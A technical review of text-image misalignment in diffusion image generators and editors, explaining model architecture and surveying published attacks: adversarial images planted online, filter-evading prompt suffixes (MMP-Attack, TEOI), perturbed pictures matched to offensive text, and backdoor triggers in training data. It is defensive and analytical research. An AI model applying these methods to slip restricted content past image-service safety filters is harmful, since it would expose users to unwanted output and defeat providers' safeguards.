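# Text-image misalignment in diffusion models as a security weakness

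## How text and images steer a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Many image generators and editors that work this way accept both a written prompt and a picture, which may be a photograph to edit, a painting whose style the output should imitate, or a scene with a gap to fill. Text-image misalignment occurs when the output departs from the prompt because of something in the picture or the way the system handles it. This becomes a security weakness when someone can choose or alter the picture to make the model draw something not requested in the prompt, or leave out something that was. People can also use misalignment for protection, by altering their own photographs before publishing them so that editing models fail on them.

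Whether such an alteration works depends largely on where the picture enters the model, and designs differ a good deal on that point.

### Denoising in latent space

To train a diffusion model, engineers take a picture, mix in a known amount of random noise and have a network predict that noise. This network is the denoiser. If $z_0$ stands for the clean picture and $n$ for the noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

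$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t n,$$

where the two coefficients set how much of the picture remains. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\lVert n - e(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2,$$

in which $e$ is the denoiser's prediction and $c$ is the conditioning, a general name for any input, text or image, that steers the denoiser. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of what the denoiser predicts to be noise, and repeats.

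Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space to reduce computation. An encoder shrinks the picture to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. The denoiser works on the latent, and a decoder then turns the result back into pixels. Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people barely perceive, and a denoiser that works on pixels has to process all of it.

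The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes an image generator and editor from Alibaba, compares six such encoders, including those of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. All six shrink each side of the picture by a factor of eight and keep 16 numbers per grid cell. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, about 3.1 million numbers, becomes a latent of about 262,000. The later Qwen-Image-2.0 also contains an encoder of this type, according to *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Encoding matters for security because changes to the pixels of an input picture reach the denoiser only after some encoder has converted them.

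Since 2021, the denoiser's architecture and training target have changed, but the role of the conditioning has not. Older denoisers are U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink the latent in stages and expand it again. Newer ones are mostly diffusion transformers, which cut the latent into patches and treat each patch as a token, much as a language model treats pieces of words. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the change in training target. It describes an editor from Black Forest Labs that learns by flow matching, in which the noisy latent is a straight-line mixture $(1-t)z_0 + t\,n$ and the network predicts the direction $n - z_0$ instead of the noise alone.

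### Text encoders, CLIP and cross-attention

A denoiser works on numbers, so a separate network, the text encoder, first turns the prompt into an embedding. An embedding is the vector, or set of vectors, that an encoder produces for a text or an image. A prompt's embedding usually has one vector per token (a word or part of a word).

The text encoder in the first versions of Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI published in 2021. One half encodes images and the other encodes captions. Training on a large collection of captioned images moves the vectors of a matching image and caption closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Afterwards anyone can score how well a picture $u$ fits a sentence $v$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

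$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Both halves of CLIP ended up inside image generators: the text half as a source of conditioning for prompts, the image half as a source of conditioning for pictures.

Later models added other encoders. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lists one CLIP text encoder for Stable Diffusion 1, two for SDXL, two plus the text-only language model T5 for Stable Diffusion 3, and one plus T5 for FLUX.1. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images as well as text, so the same encoder can process both the instruction and the picture during editing.

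Inside a U-Net, the prompt acts on the latent through cross-attention, the layer type in which image positions take in information from prompt tokens. Rombach and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's current representation of the noisy latent, $\tau(y)$ is the embedding of the prompt $y$, $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the three $W$ matrices are learned in training. Each image position supplies a query, a vector representing the kind of information relevant there. Each prompt token supplies a key, which the layer compares with the query, and a value, which is the information the token contributes if the comparison score is high. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights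 that sum to 1.

If the prompt is "red bicycle wall" and a wheel is forming at some position, the scaled scores there might be 0 for "red", 2 for "bicycle" and 0 for "wall". The softmax then gives "bicycle" a weight of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each, and the position receives a blend of the three value vectors in those proportions. The model repeats this operation at every position, in many layers, at every denoising step.

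### Four routes for an input image

SDEdit (2021), the oldest of the common methods, doesn't change the network. It adds noise to the input picture until part of it is gone, then denoises the result with a new prompt. In terms of the formula above, generation begins at a middle value of $t$ instead of at pure noise. A "strength" setting determines how much noise is added. Higher strength lets the prompt change more but preserves less of the picture. The original is not used again once denoising begins. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) varied the strength between 0.3 and 0.9 to compare SDEdit with their own editor. They found that SDEdit handled changes of style reasonably well but struggled to preserve identity or isolate single objects.

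InstructPix2Pix encodes the input image into a latent and stacks it onto the noisy latent as extra input channels. At every step, the first layer of the U-Net therefore receives both the noisy values and the original image's values for each grid cell. Brooks and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, set the weights for the new channels to zero, and trained on about 450,000 synthetic examples, each consisting of an image, an instruction and an edited image. The text still enters through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion's inpainting version, which fills a masked region according to a prompt, also receives the surrounding image through added channels. Hui and Bai (2026), in *SEDiT*, explain that video inpainting networks typically receive the noisy latent, the latent of the masked footage and the mask stacked together. Stacking the inputs this way links each part of the source to the same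 position in the output.

A picture can also serve as a kind of prompt. IP-Adapter, from Tencent, is an add-on that lets a text-to-image model take a reference image, meaning an image supplied to be edited, imitated or combined with the prompt. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, pass the reference image through a frozen CLIP image encoder, which yields a single vector, and a small trained network expands that vector into four tokens. A variant draws 16 tokens from an earlier layer of the encoder and preserves more of the spatial structure. The tokens enter through new cross-attention layers, one beside each existing text layer, and the two outputs add up:

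$$Z = \text{Attention}(Q, K, V) + \lambda \cdot \text{Attention}(Q, K', V').$$

The query $Q$ is the same in both terms. $K$ and $V$ come from the text, and $K'$ and $V'$ from the reference image. The weight λ sets the strength of the image. At λ = 0 the model uses only the text, and a larger λ also makes altered reference images more effective. Ye and colleagues found that feeding text and image tokens into a single shared layer gave worse results. With separate layers, image tokens add a second vector, which may point in a different direction, and take no attention weight away from text tokens. Since the denoiser receives only what the CLIP encoder extracts, any error in the embedding reaches the denoiser too.

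Most current editors put the reference image in the same token sequence as the text and the output image. FLUX.1 Kontext encodes the reference image as latent tokens and appends them to the output image's tokens. The diffusion transformer's joint attention layers then let text, reference-image and output tokens all attend to one another. Position labels distinguish the images: an output token at row $h$ and column $w$ is labeled $(0, h, w)$, and the matching token of the first reference image is labeled $(1, h, w)$. Batifol and colleagues also tried stacking channels instead of appending tokens, but this performed worse in their initial experiments. Appending tokens also allows the reference to differ in size from the output, and the method extends to several references. In May 2026, Hui and Bai called appending tokens the prevailing paradigm in image editing.

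Shin and colleagues divide the joint attention matrix into four blocks, according to whether image or text positions attend to image or text tokens. In older U-Nets, self-attention corresponds to image positions attending to image tokens, and cross-attention to image positions attending to text tokens. These U-Nets have no counterpart to text positions attending to image tokens, the block through which the image can alter the representation of the prompt. In joint attention, each output position also divides a total weight of 1 among all tokens, so giving more weight to the reference image leaves less for the text.

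In *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention output tokens give to reference tokens, with the aim of speeding up image editors. They tested their method on FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, the editing version of Qwen-Image. Averaged over layers, output tokens gave reference tokens less than 0.3 of their total attention, so the output attends mainly to itself. The attention to reference tokens was concentrated in a few layers, was strongest in the early, noisy steps, and stayed higher for resizing an image than for changing its style. The reference can still have a strong influence, because a token's influence depends on the size of its value vector as well as its attention weight. Lin and colleagues' measure of token importance accounts for both.

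Qwen-Image-Edit encodes the input picture in two ways. Qwen2.5-VL processes it together with the instruction and feeds the result into the text stream. A latent encoder processes the picture separately and feeds tokens into the image stream. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the first path improves instruction following and the second preserves visual detail. Someone who alters the picture can therefore affect the text conditioning without changing the prompt's wording.

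These two editors date from 2025. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 2026) includes newer ones in its comparison, such as Qwen-Image-2.1 and Seedream 5.0. Some commercial systems may follow none of the four routes. Batifol and colleagues, for example, describe GPT-Image and Gemini's image generation as proprietary systems embedded in multimodal language models.

### Guidance with an image scale and a text scale

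Conditioning alone often steers too weakly, so most generators exaggerate it. In the usual method, classifier-free guidance, the program runs the denoiser once with the conditioning and once without it, and then moves further along the difference:

$$\tilde e = e(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big(e(z_t, c) - e(z_t, \varnothing)\big).$$

The symbol ∅ marks an empty input, and $s$ is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the output is pushed towards the conditioning. The model can handle an empty input because its developers blank out the conditioning in a small share of training examples. IP-Adapter uses one scale for text and reference image together, and λ sets the balance between them.

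InstructPix2Pix has two scales, $s_I$ for the input image $c_I$ and $s_T$ for the text instruction $c_T$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde e = {} & e(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing) \\
& + s_I\,\big(e(z_t, c_I, \varnothing) - e(z_t, \varnothing, \varnothing)\big) \\
& + s_T\,\big(e(z_t, c_I, c_T) - e(z_t, c_I, \varnothing)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line measures what the image adds to an empty input. The third measures what the text adds when both predictions already include the image. The formula does not contain $e(z_t, \varnothing, c_T)$, the prediction from the text alone. With $s_I = 1.5$ and $s_T = 7.5$, collecting terms gives −0.5 times the prediction from the empty input, −6 times the image-only prediction and 7.5 times the prediction from image and text together.

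The asymmetry comes from the derivation. Brooks and colleagues write the probability of an output latent $z$, given both inputs, as

$$P(z \mid c_T, c_I) \propto P(z)\,P(c_I \mid z)\,P(c_T \mid c_I, z),$$

and each factor, after taking logarithms and derivatives, becomes one line of the formula. The last factor is the probability of the instruction given the output and the input image. One could equally factor the expression the other way round, with the image conditional on the text. Brooks and colleagues mention this option and report that their own order worked better for their purpose.

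They usually got the best results with $s_T$ between 5 and 10 and $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5, and adjusted both for each picture. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023), a study of more precise editing, describes the same trade-off, in which a higher image scale preserves detail but weakens the instruction, and a higher text scale risks changing too much. The text scale multiplies the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the instruction, so its larger value does not necessarily mean that text has more influence than the image. If a particular image makes the two predictions nearly the same, a large $s_T$ multiplies something close to zero. If the image distorts the difference, a large $s_T$ amplifies the distortion.

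The formula applies to InstructPix2Pix and its descendants, but not to all image-editing models. The open version of FLUX.1 Kontext, for example, went through guidance distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce guided predictions directly, so its users do not combine three predictions at each step.

### Three failures called misalignment

The word "misalignment" covers at least three different faults in this field, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

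An encoder may produce an embedding that does not match what people see in the image. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a teapot so slightly that people still see a teapot, but its CLIP embedding is now close to that of a bicycle. A generator with an IP-Adapter then tends to draw a bicycle. The denoiser has worked as trained, because it was conditioned on an embedding close to that of a bicycle.

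In other cases the encoders are accurate, but the denoiser gives the image more weight than the prompt. For example, a user uploads a picture of a kitchen, asks for a red kettle on the stove, and gets the same kitchen back. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with anything. In inpainting, this failure is called prompt neglect. The model continues the surrounding scene and omits the object named in the prompt. A better image encoder would not help, because the problem is how the denoiser weighs two correct inputs.

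Safety measures may examine the text but not the image. The prompt "make the lighting warmer" passes any word filter, whatever the accompanying picture shows. The model may follow both inputs perfectly, in which case the gap is in the service around it. A safety checker is a classifier that blocks prompts or finished images it judges unsafe. It closes the gap only if it covers the stage where the unwanted content appears. Some developers also work on the model itself. Batifol and colleagues report using classifier-based filtering and adversarial training to prevent FLUX.1 Kontext from generating non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Such measures can in principle work whichever input the content comes from.

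The faults can occur together. An altered reference image may exploit an encoder's errors and also get past a text filter because the accompanying prompt is harmless. To tell the faults apart, an investigator can compare the image's embedding with that of an unaltered copy, change the relative strength of image and text, and check which inputs the safety checker receives.

### Who controls the picture and who writes the prompt

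An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered by optimization to make a model give a wrong response of the attacker's choosing. What the attacker can achieve with it depends on who controls the text prompt.

| Situation | Supplies or alters the picture | Writes the prompt | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted upload | A user | The same user | Obtain an output that the service means to refuse |
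| Planted image | A stranger who posts it online | An innocent user who downloads it | Make the service produce an unwanted output for someone else |
| Fixed prompt | A user | The service | Make the output depart from the service's instruction |
| Protected photograph | The owner of the photograph | Whoever later tries to edit it | Make the edit fail |

An attacker who plants a crafted image for other people to use must make it look ordinary, whereas one who uploads it directly has no one to deceive and can alter it as visibly as the service allows. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) examines planted images on services that use IP-Adapter. The attacker posts a slightly altered copy of an image such as a popular painting. An innocent user downloads it to imitate the style, receives an offensive output, and blames the provider for a biased model. Blocking the output only partly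 solves the provider's problem, because the user then sees the service refuse an innocent request.

Fixing the prompt so that the user controls only the image does not fully protect a diffusion model, because an altered image can still keep the model from following the prompt. Even without an attacker, a fixed prompt may matter little. SEDiT, Hui and Bai's subtitle remover for video, always uses the same instruction to remove the subtitles and preserve the rest, and Hui and Bai write that this prompt has "almost no impact" on the result. This is unsurprising, since the training used the same prompt throughout and the network could learn the task from the video alone.

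Photo owners use a method similar to an attacker's to protect their images, by adding a protective perturbation, a small change meant to make editing models fail. The owner must add it before knowing which model someone will use and cannot revise copies already in circulation, whereas the person editing can switch to another model.

All four situations concern images supplied to a model that has already been trained. Poisoning the training data is a separate threat, in which the attacker plants examples during training so that a word or visual pattern later triggers a preset output. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained InstructPix2Pix with triggers in both text and image and measured how much each contributed. In one typical setting, the text trigger's contribution was 0.95 and the image trigger's was 0.0045. Across all settings, the image trigger's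 contribution never exceeded 0.14. This result does not carry over to attacks that alter the inputs and leave the model untouched, but it shows that the image does not dominate in every kind of attack.

Attacks also differ in the access they need. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's internals and can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the result. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes the image on one model and tries it on another, hoping the two share a weakness. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who has the image encoder but not the rest of the service. This is realistic for IP-Adapter, which relies on encoders that anyone can download, but the assumption would fail for a service with a private encoder.

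The remaining quantity is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed per pixel, written ε. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual condition is

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Chen and colleagues use ε = 8/255 by default, so no colour value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, about 3 per cent of the range. A small budget limits how visible the change can be, but does not guarantee that it will go unnoticed or survive uploading. The same shift shows more on a clear sky than on gravel, and websites that recompress or resize uploads may destroy part of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues assume that the altered file reaches the service as a lossless PNG, which favours the attacker.

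## Where text and image embeddings disagree

CLIP's cosine score measures how well a caption fits a picture, and several attacks exploit cases where the score doesn't match what people see or read. This happens because CLIP's training compares only some pairs of inputs, and only relative to one another.

### What CLIP training compares

In each training step, the program takes a batch of $N$ captioned pictures and computes the cosine between every picture and every caption. For picture $i$, with vector $u_i$, and captions with vectors $v_1$ to $v_N$, the loss is

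$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/T)},$$

where $T$ is a small learned number. A second term does the same for each caption across all the pictures. The loss falls as the right caption pulls ahead of the others in the batch.

The training loss depends only on how far the matching caption's score exceeds the others. Suppose a photograph of a teapot scores 0.30 with "a teapot" and 0.15 with "a bicycle". If every caption's score for this photograph fell by 0.1, its loss would stay the same, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax would shrink by the same factor. Training therefore does not require a matching pair to reach any particular score. The loss also never compares two captions or two pictures directly, so training affects the distances between captions, and between pictures, only indirectly. Because the training set consists of ordinary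 pictures, training does not constrain the score of a picture that has been altered pixel by pixel.

In a trained CLIP model, image vectors occupy one region and caption vectors another, a separation called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022), which later papers cite for this finding, reports a gap between 0.34 and 0.35 in each of four models trained from scratch with 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation, reviewed in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), is that the random initial weights already place the two encoders' outputs in separate narrow cones, which training fails to merge. Other experiments found that initialization does not explain the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to the training loss itself, which leaves the vectors crowded into a small part of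 a high-dimensional space.

Closing the gap does not necessarily fix the scores. Moving all text vectors towards the image vectors by the same amount would narrow the gap, but *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) warns that such shifts can distort the distances between unpaired items. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which a smaller gap did not always improve performance.

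The score also leaves out information that the vectors contain. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes how CLIP fails to use word order when it compares a caption with a picture. "A red cup on a blue table" and "a blue cup on a red table" then get similar scores against either scene, although the text vectors alone still distinguish them. A linear map trained to correct this also narrowed the gap on three datasets but widened it slightly on a fourth.

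### Prompts that mix and pictures that cluster

Text and image embeddings also differ in which items are neighbours. In *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) made 400 prompts by putting "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" into each of 100 sentence templates written by ChatGPT. They embedded the prompts with the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated pictures from them, and embedded the pictures with CLIP's image encoder. They then plotted both sets of embeddings with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. The four subjects mix together on the text map but form separate clusters on the image map.

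Their explanation is that the text encoder spreads its emphasis over all the words, so the template matters at least as much as the subject, while the image encoder responds mostly to the main object. In one template, "a {noun} is sitting on a bench in a park", swapping "cat" for "dog" changes only one of the ten words but replaces the main object in the picture.

This is plausible, but the plot is limited evidence for it. A t-SNE map gives a fair idea of which points are near neighbours, but it does not preserve large distances, and a direction that cleanly separates cats from dogs in hundreds of dimensions can disappear in a two-dimensional map. The text embeddings may therefore contain information about the subject even though their map is mixed. The image map is evidence that they do, since the pictures could not have clustered by subject unless the denoiser had recovered the subject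 from the encoded prompts.

Yang and colleagues also report Euclidean distances for 12 prompts, which combine three templates with the four subjects. In text space, prompts from the same template are 0.1 to 1.8 apart, and prompts from different templates are 7.3 to 21.4 apart. In image space, pictures of the same subject are 1.3 to 10.9 apart, and pictures of different subjects are 11.8 to 41.0 apart. The ranges don't overlap in either space, but three templates out of 100 are a small sample.

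These distances probably come from the t-SNE map, not the original vectors. For the four pictures made from the bench template, the printed distances are 21.6 for cat and dog, 26.8 for cat and person, 39.9 for cat and bird, 26.0 for dog and person, and 25.1 for dog and bird. If the four points lie in a plane, these five distances leave only two possible values for person and bird, about 21.4 and about 51. In a space with more dimensions, any value between the two would also be possible. The printed value is 21.4. If the distances do come from the map, they add no evidence beyond the plot. Distances between the original vectors, averaged over all 400 prompts, would show how large the difference is.

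### A suffix chosen with two targets

Yang and colleagues used this observation to build an attack called MMP-Attack. It appends four tokens to a prompt such as "a photo of person" so that the model draws a bird instead of a person. The attacker needs the CLIP model but not the denoiser, and generates no images while searching for the tokens. To imitate a service that blocks certain words, the search excludes the target word and its 19 nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.

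The search compares the embedding $v$ of the whole prompt, suffix included, with two targets. One is the embedding of the sentence "a photo of bird". The other is the CLIP embedding of an actual picture of a bird. The search looks for the suffix that maximizes

$$\cos(v, v_{\text{picture}}) + \lambda \cos(v, v_{\text{text}}),$$

with λ = 0.1 by default. This λ weighs the two targets and is unrelated to the one in IP-Adapter. The text target alone is a weak guide, because "a photo of person" already shares most of its wording with "a photo of bird" and may lie close to it before the search begins. The picture's embedding has no sentence template to match, so approaching it depends more on the subject. The generator never receives the picture. MMP-Attack is an attack through the prompt, and the image serves only to choose the words.

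The tests used all 20 ordered pairs of five objects (car, dog, person, bird and knife), with 100 images per pair. An output counted as a success if an object detector found the target but not the original. In *Cheating Suffix*, another version of the same work, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compare the results with those of two earlier methods they adapted to this task. QF-Attack searches for a suffix with a genetic algorithm, and MMA-Diffusion searches with gradients. Both adaptations use only a text target.

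| Method | Success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Success on Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Four random tokens | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| QF-Attack, adapted | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion, adapted | 43.2% | 29.9% |
| MMP-Attack | 81.8% | 86.4% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 use different CLIP models, so moving suffixes between them is a meaningful test of transfer. Suffixes found on 1.4 worked in 50.4 per cent of images on 2.1, and those found on 2.1 worked in 66.8 per cent on 1.4. For the commercial generator DALL-E 3, Yang and colleagues show two successful examples but report no success rate. All of these models predate 2025.

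Some suffixes work partly by naming the target in words that the filter missed, such as a make of car or a breed of dog. Others are less obvious, such as a four-token suffix that turned cars into birds even though each token left the car in place when used alone. A suffix can also work on a prompt it was not made for, with success rates ranging from 34 to 99 per cent depending on the combination.

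It is hard to tell how much each target contributes. Yang and colleagues tested the attack without the text target by setting λ to 0, then raised λ in steps up to 1. Success rose slightly above the picture-only level, peaked near λ = 0.1 and then fell quickly. They published these results only as a curve, without numbers, so dropping the text target appears to reduce success modestly, but the exact amount is unknown. They did not run MMP-Attack without the picture target. The nearest substitute is the adapted MMA-Diffusion, which scored 38.6 percentage points lower on version 1.4, but it also uses a different search procedure, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the missing picture target.

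Yang and colleagues conclude from the curve that the image plays the more prominent role. The modality gap could also partly explain the curve. Cosine similarities between text and images tend to vary within a narrow range. For example, the average similarity between the generated images and the target sentence rose only from 0.200 without a suffix to 0.265 with the attack. If similarities between two texts vary more widely, the image term needs a larger weight just to have a comparable effect on the search.

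### A picture matched to an unrelated text

The same kind of search can run over pixels instead of words. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, start with a picture $x$ and a text $t$ that has nothing to do with it. They adjust the pixels in small steps to reduce

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_I(x + \Delta x) - f_T(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders and $\Delta x$ is the change to the picture. This is a white-box attack on the encoders. Most of the experiments used ImageBind, a model from Meta that embeds several media in one space and takes its text and image encoders from an open version of CLIP. In one harmless demonstration, Salman and colleagues altered photographs of a stop sign, a junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel, and ImageBind then labeled all five "speed limit 70".

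The abstract by Salman and colleagues reports a 100 per cent success rate, meaning that for every altered picture, ImageBind gave the target text the highest probability in a list of candidates. The three lists contained 68 one-token, 332 two-token and 592 three-token offensive comments. ImageBind computes these probabilities from the same embeddings that the procedure had moved closer together, so the test mainly confirms that the optimization converged. This is still a strong result about the encoders, because it held for every text in the lists. Salman and colleagues did not test any image generators, so the success rate does not apply to those.

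Salman and colleagues call the changes "unnoticeable", which also needs some qualification. They set no fixed perturbation budget, and the largest change in a picture averaged 0.09, 0.07 and 0.03 for the three lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. These averages are about 23, 18 and 8 of the 255 colour steps, so the first two exceed the budget of 8/255 that Chen and colleagues use by default. However, Salman and colleagues count only about 25 pixels that change by more than 0.1, and standard measures of image quality stay high.

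Adding random noise changes the labels of altered pictures much more easily than those of ordinary pictures. Salman and colleagues use this to detect tampering. They classify a picture with and without noise, and treat a changed label as a sign that it was altered. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to optimize a picture to keep its label under noise, so the detector's success on these pictures doesn't show that it would stop such an attacker.

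### Searching through the denoiser

An attacker who can use the denoiser itself does not need the text and image embeddings to agree. *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion* (Du, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes such an attack, called TEOI, which assumes full access to the model. The attacker picks a target image and looks for a prompt that reads as something else but makes the model generate an image similar to the target.

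In TEOI, the attacker keeps the denoiser's weights fixed and uses its ordinary training loss to adjust the vectors of some prompt tokens until the denoiser predicts the noise added to the target image well. The other tokens stay frozen and give the prompt its misleading meaning. Because a user can submit only words, the procedure repeatedly replaces each optimized vector with that of the nearest token that a word filter allows.

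Du and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL with four word filters. On everyday photographs, TEOI succeeded at least once in four tries in 77.2 per cent of cases, and in a single try in 57.9 per cent. The adapted MMA-Diffusion averaged about 61 per cent with four tries and 42 per cent with one. An image counted as a success if its similarity to the target exceeded a preset threshold, so the rates depend on where that threshold was set.

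Du and colleagues also tried prompts on two commercial services, using images in categories that such services often restrict. Success rates within four tries ranged from 6 to 52 per cent on Midjourney and from 44 to 92 per cent on Leonardo.AI. Leonardo.AI is a customized version of SDXL, the model on which they had optimized the prompts, so its higher rates are weaker evidence that the prompts transfer to an unfamiliar system. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 to avoid restricted content reduced success within four tries on such images from 59–76 per cent to 13–16 per cent.

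The extension to image inputs changes the pixels of a source picture and the embedding of an editing instruction at the same time, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Du and colleagues tested it on StyleCLIP, an editor based on a generative adversarial network, so the results don't show how well the joint attack would work on a diffusion editor. The success rate with four tries averaged 83 per cent across the filters. They attribute the improvement over the text-only attack to the altered pixels, but the text-only figures come from other models and pictures. A text-only run on StyleCLIP would have isolated the effect of the altered pixels.

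### What reaches the denoiser

A generator can follow its prompt even if its text and image embeddings disagree. When Stable Diffusion works from a prompt alone, it does not use CLIP's image encoder, and the denoiser never computes the cosine similarity between text and image embeddings. The denoiser learned in training what to draw for the text vectors it received, wherever they lay, so a constant offset from the image vectors need not do any harm.

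The comparison also uses different vectors than the denoiser does. Yang and colleagues describe a prompt's embedding as a single vector, but Du and colleagues note that diffusion models typically take the text encoder's output for every token. Two prompts with similar single-vector embeddings can still differ sharply at the token for "cat" or "dog", and cross-attention can use that difference.

Yang and colleagues' control runs support the same conclusion. Without a suffix, the detector failed to find the requested object in only 1.6 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5.0 per cent from version 2.1. The models therefore nearly always drew the object named in a simple prompt, even though their text space was mixed up. MMP-Attack and TEOI succeed by supplying unusual strings of words that, once encoded, steer the denoiser towards something a human reader would not expect. The model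 still follows its text conditioning, and no input picture overrides it.

An altered picture like those in *Unaligning Everything* could mislead a generator that uses the picture's CLIP embedding as conditioning, as IP-Adapter does. However, making an embedding match one text better than the others in a list is easier than making the generator produce a recognizable object. Because of the modality gap, an image embedding that coincides with a text embedding may also lie far from the image embeddings on which the adapter was trained. Its effect on the output can only be determined by generating images.

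A direct test of the inference would compare otherwise similar generators with different degrees of mismatch between their text and image encoders, and count how often each one omits something named in the prompt. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Du and colleagues ran such a test. The open diffusion models they used rely only on CLIP encoders for text conditioning, while newer models such as FLUX.1 also use T5. T5 has no paired image encoder, so its part of the conditioning has no shared text-image space in which to measure a mismatch.

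## Why the image can outweigh the prompt

*HD-Painter* (Manukyan, Sargsyan et al., 2023) describes two forms of prompt neglect in inpainting models. The model may fill the masked region with background, so a request for a boat on a lake produces only more water. It may also complete a nearby object that the mask partly covers, so a request for a vase beside a half-hidden chair produces the rest of the chair.

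### Prompt neglect in older inpainting models

To measure how well inpainting models follow the prompt, Manukyan and colleagues took 10,000 labeled objects from COCO, a public collection of photographs, masked each one and used its label as the prompt. They then ran an object detector on the filled region to check for the named object. The detector found it in 51.4 per cent of outputs from the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.0, 53.9 per cent from the inpainting version of SDXL and 59.0 per cent from DreamShaper, a community-made variant of Stable Diffusion.

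The prompt always named the object originally in the masked area, so the surroundings suited it, yet the models still failed in more than 40 per cent of cases. Some of those failures may be badly drawn objects that the detector missed. Manukyan and colleagues also had to simplify the mask outlines, because models given a precise silhouette tended to draw whatever fitted it. All these models predate 2025, so the failure rates do not carry over to current tools.

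Manukyan and colleagues suspect that the self-attention layers contribute to prompt neglect. In these layers, image positions take in information from one another without access to the prompt. In their plots of the attention scores, positions inside the hole were most similar to surrounding positions that had little to do with the prompt. Because this is only a correlation, they tested the idea by lowering the scores that linked positions inside the hole to such surroundings. DreamShaper's rate rose from 59.0 to 64.2 per cent without retraining. A second technique, which pushes each denoising step towards stronger attention to the prompt inside the hole, brought it to 67.6 per cent. Self-attention therefore contributes to prompt neglect, but changing it alone recovered only about an eighth of the failures.

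*FreeCond* (Hsiao, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) looks for the cause in training. Stable Diffusion's inpainting version learned to reconstruct pictures with about a quarter of their area hidden at random, using a caption of the whole picture. If the caption is "a dog on a beach" and the mask covers only sand, the correct fill is more sand. A model trained on many such examples learns to rely on the surroundings and discount the caption.

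Hsiao and colleagues could not obtain the original training masks, so they simulated the procedure on COCO. The random mask left the object wholly or partly visible in over 80 per cent of cases, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it. *HD-Painter* provides better evidence. Manukyan and colleagues rebuilt SmartBrush, which trains with masks placed over objects, and it drew the named object in 66.4 per cent of cases, against 59.0 per cent for DreamShaper's ordinary inpainting version. However, SmartBrush also changes the training captions, so the masks may not explain the whole difference.

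In another experiment, Hsiao and colleagues made the prompt conflict with the image by replacing the correct label for each of 600 masked objects from COCO with a random one. They then computed CLIP scores, which are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, between the outputs and both labels.

| Setting | Score with the prompt given | Score with the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 18.66 | 18.66 |
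| Correct prompt, mask shifted by 25 pixels | 18.61 | 18.61 |
| Random prompt | 15.57 | 15.62 |
| Random prompt, mask shifted by 25 pixels | 15.09 | 16.38 |

With a random prompt, the outputs matched the requested object no better than the original one. Shifting the mask exposed part of the original object and moved the outputs further towards it. The prompt still had some effect, since replacing it lowered the score with the original label by about three points. In one case, the prompt asked for a zebra in place of a motorcyclist, and the model drew a person in zebra-patterned clothes.

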